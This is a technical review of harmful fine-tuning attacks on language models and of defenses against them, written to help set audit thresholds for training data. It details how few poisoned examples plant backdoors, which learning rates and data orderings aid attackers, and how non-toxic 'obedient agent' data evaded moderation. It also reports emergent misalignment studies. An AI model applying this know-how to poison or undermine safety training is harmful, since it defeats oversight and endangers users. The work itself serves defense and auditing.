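# Training-Time Defenses Against Harmful Fine-Tuning and What They Mean for Audit Thresholds

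## Harmful fine-tuning, its defenses and what an audit threshold is

Harmful fine-tuning is the weakening of a language model's safety training through further training on data that contains harmful examples. Someone may plant these examples deliberately, or they may slip in because nobody checked the data. Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, most of which change the training process rather than the data. If a well-defended model can train on some harmful examples without becoming less safe, an auditor might reasonably pass a dataset that contains a few. Whether that is wise depends on how many harmful examples the defense can tolerate, what kind they are, and which training settings are used.

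### How fine-tuning undoes safety alignment

Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests while staying helpful on harmless ones. Developers usually do this by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts and answers, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that further training can undo the effects of both methods. People do such training when they want an aligned model to handle their own task.

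The usual tool for that is SFT again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write its objective as a search for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the aligned reference, the safety-trained model before this fine-tuning. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training lowers the sum by making the target answers more probable, whether an answer explains how to forge an identity card or does a piece of arithmetic correctly. The sum has no term that measures safety or keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

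This explains why a model would reproduce the harmful answers in its training set, but not why it also starts to comply with harmful requests it has never seen. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey they have kept updating into 2026, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on harmful data. Its loss also fell on harmful answers that were not in the training set, while its loss on the original safety examples rose with the share of harmful data. They suggest that the model forgets its refusals and, at the same time, recovers harmful knowledge from its original training on web text. They call these plausible reasons for the damage, which seems the right strength of claim.

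Most of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices instead. According to *LoRA* (2021), this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. LoRA reduces the computing power needed for both customization and attacks, and several of the attacks that Huang and colleagues list used it.

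Several groups discovered the problem in October 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models for five epochs (passes through the data) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested them on 330 new harmful requests. They measured the share of answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the worst score, 5 out of 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that share rose from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten examples and to 91.8% with 100. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama-2 took five gradient steps.

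These training sets contained only harmful examples, so the ten examples made up all of the data. The result does not show what ten harmful examples would do among thousands of good ones.

### Who controls the training run

Harmful examples reach a model in three rather different settings, and a finding from one does not automatically carry over to the others.

| Setting | Who chooses the data | Who sets the learning rate | Who sets the number of steps |
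|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Customer | Provider | Provider, though some services let the customer choose the number of epochs |
| Developer's own post-training | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Open weights | Whoever holds the weights | Whoever holds the weights | Whoever holds the weights |

In a fine-tuning service, a company such as OpenAI aligns a model once, then runs a short second round of training on each file a customer uploads. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) points out that the provider does not repeat the expensive part of alignment, and so takes for granted that the model will still refuse harmful requests afterwards. Huang and colleagues assume that the customer controls only the data, while the provider picks the algorithm and its settings and may filter the upload. They think harmful data is uploaded by accident more often than as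 a deliberate attack.

Their account of control is slightly too simple. OpenAI's interface in 2023 let Qi and colleagues choose the number of epochs, which made a large difference. In a second attack, they wrote ten examples with no toxic content that trained the model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent". With the same data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst-scored answers to 7.3% of harmful requests after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Any statement about how many bad examples a model can tolerate therefore needs to include the training recipe.

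A developer's own post-training, meaning everything after the first long run on web text, looks easier to defend because the developer can remove or rewrite examples, lower the learning rate or apply a defense at any point. Violations in this data may come from careless annotators, another model's faulty output or outsiders. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the alignment stage "both a defense and a target", since attackers can poison alignment datasets. Unlike in the service setting, however, the contaminated data may be the data that should teach the model to refuse. In that case there is no finished aligned model to use as a reference yet, so a defense that works by keeping the model close to one can't be used. Experiments that start from a fully aligned model and add a customer's file don't cover this case directly.

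With open weights, anyone who downloads the model controls the whole fine-tuning run. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with built-in defenses. For each pairing of a model with one of nine attacks, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the worst attack pushed every model above 0.74. This figure shows how models fare against an adversary who can tune everything. It doesn't estimate the effect of a few stray violations, because the fine-tuning attacks that used harmful data used nothing else. An audit threshold has no role in this setting, because nobody checks the data before training to enforce one.

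### Defenses before, during and after fine-tuning

Researchers usually classify defenses by when they act. Recent work still follows this scheme, including *SLDR* (2026), which repairs a few safety-sensitive layers after harmful fine-tuning. Four families of defenses are relevant to tolerance.

Before fine-tuning, a provider can change the alignment training to make the model resist harmful updates. Vaccine, from February 2024, disturbs the model's internal representations during alignment and trains it to keep refusing anyway. The provider does this once, as *Antibody* (2026) notes, and every later customer starts from the same hardened model. The drawback is that the provider must do it without knowing what the customer will upload.

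Two families of defenses act during fine-tuning. One mixes safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data, as SafeInstr did in September 2023, shortly before the attacks that made the problem widely known. The other adds penalties or constraints that keep the model close to its aligned state, for instance by limiting how much its probabilities for the first few words of an answer can change. Both require control of the training run, so service providers and developers can use them, but they can't stop an attacker who downloads the model and fine-tunes it independently.

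After fine-tuning, a provider can try to realign the model. Safe LoRA, for example, projects the changes made by fine-tuning onto directions in weight space that its designers associate with safety. According to *Antibody*, one reason to prefer this approach is that other defenses may work only with particular fine-tuning settings, whereas the provider can repair the model whatever settings were used.

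Filtering the data is the obvious alternative to all four. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. On a file with 100 harmful examples and 900 harmless ones, a filter with those error rates would leave about eight harmful examples in place and remove about 33 harmless ones. Tolerance is worth measuring because even a good filter can leave some violations in the dataset.

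### The usual experiment

Much of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, which simulates a customer's upload. Researchers take a small open model and align it, or start from one that its developer has already aligned. They then build a fine-tuning set, often of about 1,000 examples. A share $p$, the harmful ratio, consists of harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset that pairs harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. The rest comes from an ordinary task such as SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, or GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Akram and colleagues write the mixture as

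$$D_{\text{user}} = (1-p)\,D_B + p\,D_H$$

with $D_B$ for the benign examples and $D_H$ for the harmful ones. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, the model trains on this set for 20 epochs with LoRA. At $p = 0.1$ it therefore meets 100 harmful pairs, 20 times each.

The harmful score (HS) is the share of the model's answers to new harmful questions that a classifier judges unsafe. Task accuracy is the share of ordinary test items the model gets right, and it shows whether a defense has spoiled the customization the customer paid for. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changes as $p$ rises, even while the harmful score climbs, so a provider who monitored only accuracy would not notice the increase in unsafe answers.

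Some papers instead report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behavior that the harmful data was meant to teach. Papers detect that behavior in different ways. The *SafeTuneBed* benchmark, for example, counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so a 10% ASR there and a 10% harmful score elsewhere measure different things. Test datasets also vary. Of 24 defenses that Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla reviewed, over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense used.

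The recipe also slightly favors the defender. Huang and colleagues say they chose their learning rate partly because it limits how much fine-tuning raises the harmful score, and they expect a mainstream provider would choose it for the same reason. A careful provider may well do so, but the results then describe fine-tuning under settings chosen partly to limit harm.

A bigger difficulty for an auditor is the range of $p$ tested. *SafeTuneBed* has a low setting of 5% and a high setting of 30%. Akram and colleagues motivate their work with small harmful fractions but, as they acknowledge, test only $p = 1$ (100%), with ten test prompts and a single run per setting. An auditor deciding whether to pass a dataset is more likely to worry about 1% or 0.1%.

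### Tolerance, critical count and audit threshold

A violation is a training example that breaks the written principles the model should follow, whether somebody planted it or it got in by accident. Contamination means the violations in a fine-tuning set, given as both a count $k$ and a share $k/n$ of the set's $n$ examples.

Write $H(k)$ for the harm that evaluators measure after a model trains on a set with $k$ violations, and $H(0)$ for the harm they measure when the same model trains on clean data under the same recipe. Tolerance is the largest $k$ for which

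$$H(k) - H(0) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a margin stated in advance, and where every smaller count meets the condition as well.

Tolerance is measured against clean fine-tuning rather than the aligned reference, so it captures only the harm that the violations add, not whether the total harm is acceptable. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, and its rate of worst-scored answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with no planted violations. With a margin of two points, a contaminated Alpaca run that ended at 33% would count as within tolerance, although the resulting model would be far less safe than the one the provider started with.

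The critical count, $k^*$, is the number of violations at which an auditor assumes that harm exceeds the margin. The auditor has to assume this number because experiments test only a few values. Suppose a defense keeps harm within the margin when 5% of a 5,000-example set is harmful but not when 30% is. Then $k^*$ could be anywhere from 251 to 1,500, and a cautious auditor would use 251.

An audit threshold is the largest count or rate of violations at which an auditor lets a dataset go into training. Researchers can measure tolerance, but the auditor chooses the threshold and can always set it at zero. A threshold above zero is safe only if the true number of violations, including those the auditor missed, stays below $k^*$ in every dataset that passes.

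An audit threshold can be stated as a count or as a rate, and the two set very different limits as dataset size changes. A 1% threshold allows 10 violations in a set of 1,000 examples and 1,000 in a set of 100,000, whereas a threshold of 10 violations allows only 0.01% of the larger set. If harm depends on the number of violations rather than their share, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found for planted backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a fixed percentage becomes more permissive as datasets grow.

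Most experiments use overtly harmful answers like those in BeaverTails, but an audit against written principles would also look for answers that flatter the user, invent a source or claim unfounded certainty. Such faults are harder to detect. The ten "obedient agent" examples got past both OpenAI's moderation tool and the GPT-4 judge, which had flagged all 100 overtly harmful examples. The standard test may also miss the damage these faults do. A model that had learned from its training data to flatter people could still refuse every dangerous request and get a harmful score of zero. Evidence that a model tolerates 50 BeaverTails pairs, as measured by harmful score, is therefore not evidence that it can tolerate 50 violations of some other principle.

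## How much contamination an undefended model tolerates

The number of violations an undefended model tolerates depends mostly on what those violations teach it. Fewer than a hundred examples can plant a hidden behavior in a model, even when they make up less than 0.1% of its fine-tuning data. But GPT-4o still looked harmless on standard tests after training on 600 wrong answers in a set of 6,000. An auditor would choose a very different threshold depending on which of these results they relied on.

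### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a trained behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever three Latin-sounding words followed them, and repeated part of the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each training set contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with the trigger paired with harmful answers, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger paired with refusals.

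For a given number of poisoned examples, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) was about the same with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. It is unclear why GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

Their most exact figures come from a milder backdoor, which made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German when it saw the trigger. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The team fitted a formula to these runs, with $n$ for the size of the set and $k$ for the number of poisoned examples:

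$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

As $k$ grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and ASR approaches 100%. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. With these constants, a set of 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples than a set of 1,000. The formula is a guide to little more than the shape of the curve. It predicts 80% ASR at about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, well below the number the team measured, and the team warns that other formulas could fit about as well.

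One Llama model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the backdoor trigger and refused all of those that didn't. An auditor who tested it without the trigger would have missed the backdoor and wrongly concluded that the model tolerated 100 poisoned examples.

The matched refusals probably helped keep the model safe on ordinary requests, since they showed it exactly when to refuse. They also make the experiment less useful to an auditor, because it doesn't show how many harmful answers would weaken the model's refusals in general if the data had no trigger and no matched refusals. Papers that compare defenses report undefended baselines for that case, though usually with 5% or more of the data harmful.

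An attack with an ASR of 80% is also nearly complete, so this backdoor's critical count must be lower than the count at which ASR passed 80%.

### Learning rate and order

A backdoor needs considerably fewer poisoned examples at a higher learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the weights. In a set of 1,000 examples, the German backdoor needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% attack success when Souly and colleagues set OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier to 16, and 90 when they set it to 1. Llama also needed fewer at higher learning rates, in sets of 10,000.

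Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 therefore raised the number of examples the attacker needed by a factor of 4.5. A provider can make this change easily, though a lower rate presumably also slows the learning that the customer wants. The provider also has to control the setting. OpenAI's interface let the team choose the multiplier, so a malicious customer could have chosen 16.

The order of the data also matters. Attacks on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the training set. Putting them all at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor. Putting 100 or more at the end worked well with a constant learning rate but failed when the rate fell steadily during training, since the last updates were then very small. A critical number of poisoned examples measured under one schedule may be wrong under another,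 and it is safer to plan for shuffled data and a constant learning rate.

### Wrong answers

A second group of studies looks at data that is wrong rather than overtly harmful, such as bad medical advice or code with security holes. The worry is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of faulty data starts to behave badly in general, for example by recommending crimes when asked how to make money.

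Ouyang, T and Jin (2025, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers about coding, finance, health or law. They made 10% to 90% of the answers incorrect. A language model then judged each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 questions from the same field, and separately gave an "evil rate" for its answers to general questions. The results for obviously wrong financial advice were as follows.

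| Incorrect answers in training set | "Excellent" finance answers | Dangerous finance answers | Evil rate on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 17 | 10 | 0% |
| 75% | 6 | 51 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 72 | 22.5% |

In their conclusion, Ouyang and colleagues write that both performance and safety drop dramatically when just 10% of the data is incorrect. Their numbers don't support this for safety. At 10%, the judge found no dangerous answers in finance, health or law, and the evil rate in finance and law stayed at zero up to 50%. In coding it never left zero. (The evil rates printed for health are identical to those for finance, so they can't count as separate evidence.)

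The number of answers rated "excellent" did fall at 10% incorrect data, but the errors may not be the cause. The team didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct data. Their "100% correct" point is GPT-4o as OpenAI released it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the errors with the effect of fine-tuning itself. The number of excellent finance answers is nearly the same at 10%, 25% and 50% incorrect, which suggests that fine-tuning itself caused much of the drop. Without a control fine-tuned on clean data, there is no $H(0)$, so the study can't yield a tolerance in the strict sense.

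In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on correct answers alone, and those models stayed aligned. They then trained models on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed correct and incorrect ones. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data (1,500 examples) for subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% (4,500 examples) for insecure code. They caution that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier researchers had changed models' behavior with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

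The model's internal activity changed at lower levels of contamination than its misalignment scores did. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of them interpretable. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later found features with similar effects in four open-weight models. In the OpenAI mixtures, the toxic persona became substantially more active at 5% incorrect data, or 300 examples, when misalignment scores were still zero.

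That early rise may matter, because the 5% models may not be harmless. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The clean examples mostly taught the model to behave well on prompts that didn't resemble the insecure code. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Some misalignment appeared under this prompt with as little as 5% insecure code.

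The same problem affects the most reassuring result in the OpenAI study, that good data quickly reversed the damage. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 insecure code examples and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% with 35 steps of training on secure code, using four examples per step. (That makes 140 examples, though they report 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a similar model, after training on 10,000 good conversations, still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. That rate is small, but it is about ten times the rate on the usual questions, which would hardly detect the remaining misalignment.

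### Why some studies find a count and others a percentage

Part of the difference comes from how the experiments were set up. Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues kept every set at 6,000 examples, so the number of wrong answers and their share always rose together. The 25% at which bad health advice caused misalignment could also be reported as 1,500 examples. Neither team tested whether 1,500 would do the same in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues varied the size of the set, so the evidence is stronger for a near-constant count than for a constant percentage.

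There is still a good reason to expect clean data to matter more when there is no trigger. SFT's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the training data. Suppose $k$ of $n$ examples contain the bad behavior. If a trigger marks all $k$ of them and appears nowhere else, then in the data

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{trigger}) = 1$$

however large $n$ becomes. Clean examples don't contradict this, because none of them contains the trigger. The model only needs enough poisoned examples to learn the rule. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones, then

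$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{k}{n}$$

and each added clean example pushes the model away from the bad behavior.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) test the trigger's role. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words, for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts that didn't mention Michael. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never on the control prompts. Removing all names from the data brought the rate to zero in each of nine settings.

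They explain this with a simple regression. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones and $q$ how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to linking the behavior with the task and with the trigger. The share of the behavior that the trigger then brings out is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

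With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76, because the model learns from them that the task itself doesn't call for German. With that many clean examples, the last term almost vanishes, so $L$ depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. If there are 500 of these instead of 5,000, $L$ falls to 0.25.

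This is a toy model of an unusual effect. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data closely. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. Still, it shows how a triggered behavior can depend on the number of poisoned examples, while an auditor can learn very little from their percentage.

Tolerance also depends on the behavior being taught. Answering in German after a certain phrase is a narrow rule. Emergent misalignment requires the model to generalize from bad advice to bad conduct everywhere, and clean data seems to suppress that generalization first. In the finance results above, half the training data had to be wrong before 10 of the finance answers were dangerous, and even then the evil rate on general questions was zero. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes the same order in an experiment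 that diluted a harmful adapter (a small set of added weights) with a harmless one. Broad misalignment faded before the narrow harm did. A test for broad misalignment can therefore give a reassuring percentage while the model still makes the specific mistake it learned.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of gradient steps also matters. When they continued the original training of Pythia, another open model, with more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They hypothesize that the model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. This may well affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs, but it can't explain the gap between the two groups of studies. Ouyang and colleagues trained in batches of four, so 600 wrong answers among 6,000 would have appeared in roughly 500 of the 1,500 steps. That is far more than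 the 50 to 90 single-example steps that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo its German backdoor, yet the evil rate was still zero.

### Planted and accidental violations

For planted violations, an auditor should use the number of examples rather than their share of the dataset, because an attacker can choose a rare trigger and doesn't need to poison more data as the set grows. At a high learning rate, 20 examples were enough for the German backdoor, so a critical count for this threat has to be 20 or lower. The threat applies to a developer's own post-training as well as to customer uploads. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. So few examples are hard to find. If 50 were planted in a set of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, 0.5 of them.

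A percentage is the better guide for unrelated, accidental violations scattered through the data. The experiments suggest that a model is unlikely to become broadly malicious on ordinary prompts if ordinary mistakes make up a few percent of the data, though it may still learn to repeat those mistakes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, so two sets with the same percentage of violations can have different effects.

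Many accidental violations, however, are concentrated in one topic or format. One careless annotator may handle all the questions on a topic, or a faulty model may write all the answers in a particular format. The topic or format can then become an unintended trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. An auditor who finds several violations with the same source, topic or format should treat them as if they were planted and count them, however small their share of the dataset.

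## Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data

The simplest training-time defense is to add refusals to the customer's data, so that the run that might weaken a model's refusals also reinforces them. In some experiments, this kept harm low even when 30% of the customer's data was harmful. But the effect depends heavily on which safety examples the provider adds, and a bad choice can leave the model less safe than no defense would.

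### What the mixing ratio changes

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues introduced SafeInstr in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They found that safety examples equal to 5% of the task data were enough to keep a model safe, while larger shares could make it refuse harmless requests, according to *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025). Most of the later designs below use 1% to 10%.

Suppose safety examples make up a share $r$ of the training mix. The average loss is then

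$$L(\theta) = (1-r)\,L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + r\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{user}}$ is the average loss on the customer's examples and $L_{\text{safe}}$ the average loss on the safety examples. Dividing by $1-r$ doesn't change which weights minimize the loss, and gives the form that Fang, Zhou and Chen use in *GR-SAP* (2026):

$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

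The safety weight $\lambda$ is about 0.05 when $r$ is 5%, 0.11 when it is 10% and 0.43 when it is 30%. Raising $r$ trains the model more strongly toward refusal but, in a run of fixed length, leaves fewer steps for the customer's task.

Harmful examples in the customer's data counteract this pull. If a share $p$ of the customer's examples is harmful and all the safety examples are refusals, the mix contains $\lambda/p$ refusals for every harmful answer. With $\lambda = 0.05$, that means five refusals per harmful answer when $p$ is 1%, one for every two harmful answers at 10%, and one for every six at 30%. The provider doesn't know $p$, so it doesn't know how much protection a given ratio gives.

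If a model matched this data perfectly and couldn't tell the two sets of harmful requests apart, it would comply with a share $p/(p+\lambda)$ of them, or two-thirds when $p$ is 10%. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 examples based on GSM8K, 10% of them harmful pairs from BeaverTails. The model gave unsafe answers to 76.7% of harmful test requests without a defense and 5.8% with SafeInstr and 250 safety examples, far below two-thirds. Presumably the model began by refusing, and three epochs weren't enough for it to match the contradictory data. If so, a longer run might weaken the protection.

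### Lisa

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between the two kinds of data instead of shuffling them together. Each round consists of $K_1$ training steps on safety data, then $K_2$ steps on the customer's data. The aim is to minimize $f(w) + h(w)$, where $w$ is the model's weights, $f$ is the loss on the safety data and $h$ is the loss on the customer's data.

Alternation alone lowered the harmful score only slightly. With 10% harmful data mixed into SST-2, the score fell from 51.6% with no steps on safety data to 48.4% with 100 of every 1,000 steps and 46.0% with 500. Even with all steps on safety data, it was 34.0%, so the model was not very safe to begin with.

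When the safety phase was short, the weights moved a long way between the end of one phase and the end of the next. Huang and colleagues suspected that each phase was pulling the model toward a solution that suited only its own data. Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, which penalizes the squared distance from the last checkpoint. One round has two parts:

$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

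$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \; h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde{w}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The safety phase starts from $w_t$ and ends at $\tilde{w}_{t+1}$, which then becomes the anchor for the customer phase. A larger $\rho$ keeps each phase closer to its starting point. But the anchor moves with each phase, so the model can still end up far from the aligned reference after many rounds. The proximal term lowered the harmful score by up to 6.54 points compared with alternation alone and reduced task accuracy by at most 0.43 points.

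Huang and colleagues also prove that Lisa converges when $\rho$ is large enough, under some technical assumptions. At the point it converges to, the pull of the safety data balances the pull of the customer's data. Since the customer's data includes the harmful examples, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

### Replaying the aligned model's outputs

Alssum and colleagues borrowed several defenses from continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The most successful was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, the provider stores a set $\mathcal{B}$ of safety prompts together with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. Fine-tuning then minimizes

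$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits for prompt $x$ and $z$ the stored ones. The logits carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they also record how likely the aligned model thought every alternative was.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K. It also includes Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which keeps the model's internal activations on the customer's examples close to those of the aligned reference and uses no safety data.

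| Defense | Clean data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |

LwF did as well as the other methods at 10% contamination but collapsed at 20%, so a good result at one level is no reason to expect a good result at the next. DER and Lisa, which both replay safety data, got worse only gradually.

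Another replay method, A-GEM, removes from each update the part that would increase the loss on stored safety examples. With A-GEM, 0.9% of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on clean GSM8K data, but 16.6% were unsafe when 10% of the data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such methods perform poorly when two objectives conflict, as refusing and complying do.

DER and Lisa made the model more cautious in general. With 10% harmful data in GSM8K, the undefended model refused 1.3% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. DER raised this to 14.4% and Lisa to 18.0%.

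### Which safety examples help

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model rarely has the original safety data. GR-SAP, which Fang and colleagues published in March 2026, has the model generate safety-related requests and answer them instead. Filters remove duplicate, off-topic and poorly formed requests. A second model then identifies unsafe answers, which the method replaces with safe ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the training mix. They are split equally between requests the model originally handled well and requests it handled badly, if there are enough of the second kind.

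After fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmful score of 6.28% without safety data and 0.58% with GR-SAP. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers in the self-generated data. The score was 5.91% with the raw data and 4.99% with the unsafe answers removed instead of corrected. The model apparently learned most from requests it had previously answered unsafely.

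*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses the same idea to choose from existing safety datasets. It averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and, separately, over 100 harmful answers. An example's refusal score measures how much closer its activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful one. For each candidate, DataRx subtracts the score of the model's own answer from that of the reference refusal, then keeps the examples with the largest gaps, which are requests the model doesn't yet refuse firmly.

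They tested this with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The figures below are average attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct across seven tasks. (Another table in the paper gives 17.19% and 5.48% for the two DataRx results.)

| Safety data added | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 20.24% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.23% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.70% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.50% |
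| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.31% |

Using random BeaverTails examples as safety data nearly tripled the attack success rate (ASR). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. In one that DataRx ranked among the lowest, for instance, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer goes along with the request.

This accident may be the most relevant result here for a developer's own post-training, where the data meant to teach refusal can contain violations. On GSM8K, about 72 random BeaverTails examples among some 7,200 raised the ASR from 31.0% to 67.7%. It is unclear how many of the 72 were unsafe, but if the unsafe ones caused the increase, contamination of 1% or less more than doubled the ASR. The fairly high learning rate probably made the damage worse.

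Adding more safety data doesn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues found that larger amounts of random BeaverTails data made Llama-3 progressively less safe, and that even the cleaner Aegis data sometimes raised the ASR beyond a certain point. When more data did improve safety, the model generally also refused more harmless requests. Fang and colleagues saw a similar reversal with GR-SAP when increasing the share of safety data from 10% to 30% raised Llama-3's harmful score on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that too much added data introduces noise. The larger mix may also have run out of corrected answers, since usually less than 10% of the model's generated answers were unsafe.

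### Bad advice on harmless questions

Refusals help little against wrong medical advice, because the question is harmless and the model should answer it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, therefore mixed in ordinary helpful answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or bad legal, medical or security advice, and added benign data equal to 5% of the set.

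Their best version, Interleaving++, selects this data with the help of models that they had deliberately misaligned on the other three domains. Each candidate $d$ gets the score

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

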